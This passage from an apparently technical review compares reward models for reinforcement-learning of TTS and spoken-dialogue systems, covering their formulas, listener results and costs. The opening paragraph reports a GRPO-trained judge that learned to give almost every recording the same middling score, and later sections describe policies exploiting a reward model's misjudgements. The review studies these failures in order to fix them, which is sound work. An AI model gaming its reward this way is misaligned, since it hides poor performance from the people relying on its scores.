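The judge also learned a shortcut in a side experiment. Shen and colleagues trained it with GRPO and a reward that fell as its score moved away from the human rating. It ended up giving nearly every recording the same score, and its correlation with the human ratings dropped to 0.012. They call this reward hacking, since a middling score avoids large penalties. But the judge's squared error on unfamiliar conversations also rose, from 0.275 to 0.435, so middling scores can have avoided large penalties only on the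 kind of speech it trained on. A reward that levelled off for large errors prevented the collapse, but the resulting judge was still much worse than one trained on written examples alone.

### Comparing each candidate with a human reading

The realism critic in Audio8-TTS has an easier task, because it never has to decide how natural a recording is in isolation. Cai and colleagues give it a human recording of the same sentence in the same voice. A frozen WavLM encoder converts both recordings into features, to which the team adds tracks of pitch, loudness and voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating). The critic lines the two recordings up in time and computes a learned distance d between them:

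score = −30 × tanh(d / 30)

An identical recording would score zero, and everything else scores lower.

The team ran a blind listening study of six TTS systems, all copying the same voices and reading the same sentences, to teach the critic which differences matter. The critic learned to reproduce the listeners' ranking of four of the systems, with human recordings at the top. It was also trained to lower its score each time software shortened the pauses in the speech, until none were left. On 5,600 new combinations of sentence and voice, the critic kept the right order, and it placed the two systems missing from its training roughly where listeners had.

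A critic like this can take a shortcut by recognising which system made a recording. Cai and colleagues therefore remove all the pauses and penalise the critic for any remaining difference between the systems' scores, which they treat as a fingerprint of the system. But their software leaves pitch untouched, so differences in intonation also remain, and the penalty would push a lively system and a flat one towards the same score. They report that the systems' scores move much closer together without pauses, which suggests that the critic depends heavily on pauses and rather little on intonation, even though it receives a pitch track. They acknowledge that the critic gets no equally targeted training on pitch.

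Adding the critic to the word-error and similarity rewards nevertheless cut the mean error rate on nine languages from 5.01% to 4.86% and raised similarity from 0.643 to 0.661. It also improved both averages on thirteen less common languages, although this stage used only Chinese and English prompts. The penalty for overlong recordings helped keep average length within 6% of its starting value. In a blind test, listeners rated the model "substantially higher" than earlier versions, but the team published no ratings.

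### When several readings are good

A matched recording shows one good way to read a sentence. In "The manager booked the flight", the human reader may have stressed "manager", while the model stresses "flight". Both readings are fine without context, but the model's is further from the recording.

What this does to a voice depends on how the distance works. Suppose that stress raises the pitch of a word by 4 semitones, that the text gives no clue to the right choice, and that human readers stress the earlier word in 60% of such sentences. A simple measure would treat the two pitch rises as coordinates. The average distances from the human recordings are then:

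| Model's reading | Ordinary distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full stress on the earlier word | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| Full stress on the later word | 3.4 | 19.2 |
| Half stress on both | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| No stress | 4.0 | 16.0 |

With ordinary distance, the model scores best by always choosing the more common reading, so each sentence sounds lively but the readings don't vary. With squared distance, it scores best by putting weak stress on both words. Even a completely flat reading scores better than the less common good one. A reward meant to make speech more human could therefore make it monotone again.

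Audio8-TTS is probably more likely to lose variety than to flatten speech. Its tanh formula levels off at large distances, which favours committing to one reading. The critic was also trained on speech from systems that chose their own intonation, so it may not penalise some departures from the human version. Recording one person reading a sentence with two different stresses would test this directly, by showing whether the critic gives one reading a low score when the other is the reference. Cai and colleagues report no such test. Collecting several human readings of each sentence and scoring a candidate against the nearest would remove the problem in this example, but it would require more recordings.

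### Rewarding resemblance to expert speech

The Cantonese voice for older listeners avoids this problem in principle. Its expert reward model learns a speaking style and can score sentences that no expert has recorded. Han and colleagues needed only 125 pairs of recordings, about 1.5 hours in total. Healthcare professionals read each text twice, once as they would to an older person and once like a newsreader. A frozen encoder from another TTS model summarises the prosody in 128 numbers, and a small network learns to score the version meant for an older person higher.

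The harmonic mean of this score and the pronunciation reward was meant to stop the model from improving one at the expense of the other. It failed because the expert model misjudged exaggerated speech. In one example, it gave two generated recordings raw scores of 3.50 and 3.67 and the professional's recording 2.67. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, 3.67 becomes 0.975 and 2.67 becomes 0.935. With a pronunciation reward of 0.70 for both, the combined rewards are 0.815 and 0.801. GRPO can turn even this small gap into a large advantage, and the run went wrong despite a KL weight of 0.1.

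To correct the reward model's mistakes, Han and colleagues train it over five rounds on speech generated during GRPO. In each round, they discard samples with many syllable errors or extreme scores, then train the reward model to rank the rest above the newsreader versions and below the professionals' speech. If the voice starts to exaggerate its pauses, the next reward model should give that speech a lower score.

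These rounds brought the listener rating back from 2.70 to 3.54, almost the same as before GRPO (3.55). A further stage with 5,000 new sentences raised it to 3.78 and cut syllable errors to 7.54%. In this stage, the reward model's own scores determine how it should rank recordings of similar accuracy, so the stage can't correct errors the reward model makes consistently. The eight older listeners heard only ten recordings from each voice, but the gain over the starting model was statistically significant.

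The method still favours one style. A cheerful or brisk delivery might suit some sentences better, but the reward model has no examples from which to learn this. The repeated retraining also takes more computation than keeping the scorer fixed, as RRPO does.

### Putting the reward where the fault is

All these judges give one score to a whole recording or response, so one garbled word lowers the score for all the others. Wang and Sun's W3AR, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, scores each word separately and needs no human ratings.

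They feed the recording and the correct text to Whisper. As Whisper processes each piece of text, its attention weights show which moments of the audio it draws on. For a clear word, the weights should cluster around one moment, and the peak should move forward from word to word. The reward has two equally weighted parts:

purity = share of attention within a few frames of the peak

progress = tanh(0.1 × number of frames the peak moved forward)

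A slurred word lowers purity, and a stutter or stall lowers progress. Each word's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward for that word. Wang and Sun do not divide this by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward produce small advantages.

However, the progress formula may reward slow speech. Whisper's frames last 20 milliseconds. If the peaks for neighbouring pieces of text are 10 frames apart, progress is 0.76; at half the speed, they are 20 frames apart and progress is 0.96. Purity could offset this if attention spreads out over longer words, but the paper reports no speaking rates. Neither progress nor purity favours lively pitch over flat pitch.

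W3AR worked well on CosyVoice, the predecessor of CosyVoice 2:

| Reference voices | WER before | WER after | Naturalness before | Naturalness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's training data | 5.25% | 3.21% | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| From other collections | 8.92% | 4.54% | 3.81 | 4.15 |

Twenty native English speakers gave the ratings and also compared pairs directly. For familiar voices, they preferred W3AR to the original by 39.2% to 29.7%. For unfamiliar voices, they preferred it by 42.0% to 34.4%, with fewer ties, so its lead shrank from 9.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Wang and Sun nevertheless describe the preference for unfamiliar voices as even more decisive, because W3AR's share rose.

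The error rates may look better than they should, because one version of Whisper supplied the reward and another transcribed the test speech. The listeners' ratings make it unlikely that this overlap explains the whole gain. It is less clear how much of the gain came from scoring individual words. Wang and Sun's method beat two that score whole recordings, but those also used different rewards. Training a model on the same attention reward, averaged over each sentence, would have settled the question.

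### Keeping lessons about meaning away from the sound

Conversational models need another kind of separation, because they generate the content of a reply as well as its delivery. Many output text tokens alongside speech tokens. When a reply earns a high reward for a good answer, ordinary GRPO also reinforces its speech tokens, even if the delivery is dull.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, apply the reward only to the text tokens. Ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to predict example replies, continues on both kinds of token and keeps the speech close to those examples:

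loss = (1 − λ) × supervised loss + λ × GRPO loss on text tokens

The weight λ grows when the sampled replies differ clearly in reward and at least one is good. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplies the reward, scores four replies 5, 4, 3 and 2. Their variance is 1.25, so λ is at most 0.8 × 1.25 / 4 = 0.25. With scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3, λ is below 0.04. Near-ties therefore have little influence, whereas GRPO alone would magnify them. The trainer also smooths λ over time.

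The argument for leaving speech tokens out is that AI judges rank delivery poorly. Chen and colleagues sampled eight replies to each of 40 prompts from two models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings with people's. The average rank correlations were 0.50 and 0.58 for meaning, but only 0.15 and 0.29 for sound. The replies also differed less in sound than in meaning, so a judge had less to distinguish them by.

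Training on all tokens had mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the models' expressiveness from 1 to 5 on a public test:

| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Supervised only | 2.59 | 2.71 |
| DPO on all tokens | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| WavAlign | 2.91 | 2.90 |

DPO on all tokens did severe damage, but it also cut VITA-Audio's average on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 55.0 to 35.1, so the damage seems general rather than confined to the sound. GRPO on all tokens did little harm to VITA-Audio and slightly improved Kimi-Audio. The argument for protecting speech tokens is reasonable, but the DPO result makes it look stronger than it is.

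Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the reward and these test scores, so the human comparison matters more. Three people judged each item, and WavAlign's replies sounded more natural than the original VITA-Audio's in 66.2% of cases and less natural in 20.0%. The paper gives the number of items as both 40 and 80, but only 80 fits these percentages. The human comparison did not include a version trained on all tokens, so it can't show how much the separation contributed.

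Gemini scores the spoken reply, so a good answer may lose points for an awkward pause. The update then makes the words less likely without changing the pause. The method also doesn't work for a plain TTS model, where the text is fixed and only the speech tokens can change.

### Cost, coverage and listeners

| Method | Main human input | Check on words | Prosody covered | Result with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
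| SpeechJudge | About 250,000 judgements | Judge receives the text | Part of a general verdict | 0.25 better than untuned voice |
| GSRM | 31,000 ratings | Pronunciation sub-score | Intonation, pacing, expressiveness | Won on 82% of prompts |
| Audio8-TTS | Listening study, matched recordings | Separate WER reward | Mostly pauses | Better, but no figures |
| Cantonese voice | 1.5 hours of expert recordings | Separate syllable reward | Closeness to one style | 3.78, up from 3.55 |
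| W3AR | None beyond Whisper's training | Each word | Stutters and stalls | 4.38, up from 4.07 |
| WavAlign | Example replies | Reward on text tokens | Copied from examples | More natural in 66% of cases |

These rewards require computation as well as human input. GSRM has 7 billion parameters, and the team ran it repeatedly on each response to reduce noise. The paper gives both eight and 20 as the number of judgements per response, so one pass through the 9,200 prompts would take about 294,000 or 736,000 judgements. The Audio8-TTS critic has about 319 million parameters, nearly all of them in the frozen encoder, and scores each recording once. It needs a human recording of every training sentence, but ordinary speech collections already contain these.

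GSRM covers prosody most directly, and its listeners confirmed that intonation improved. It would be a weak check on whether TTS output follows the script, because a wrong word can be perfectly pronounced. Combining it with a recogniser would catch those errors. The Audio8-TTS and Cantonese teams both kept a separate accuracy reward for this reason.

None of the six gives credit for variety between readings of the same text, whereas Alibaba's diversity reward at least attempts to. None of the listening tests checked for this variety either.
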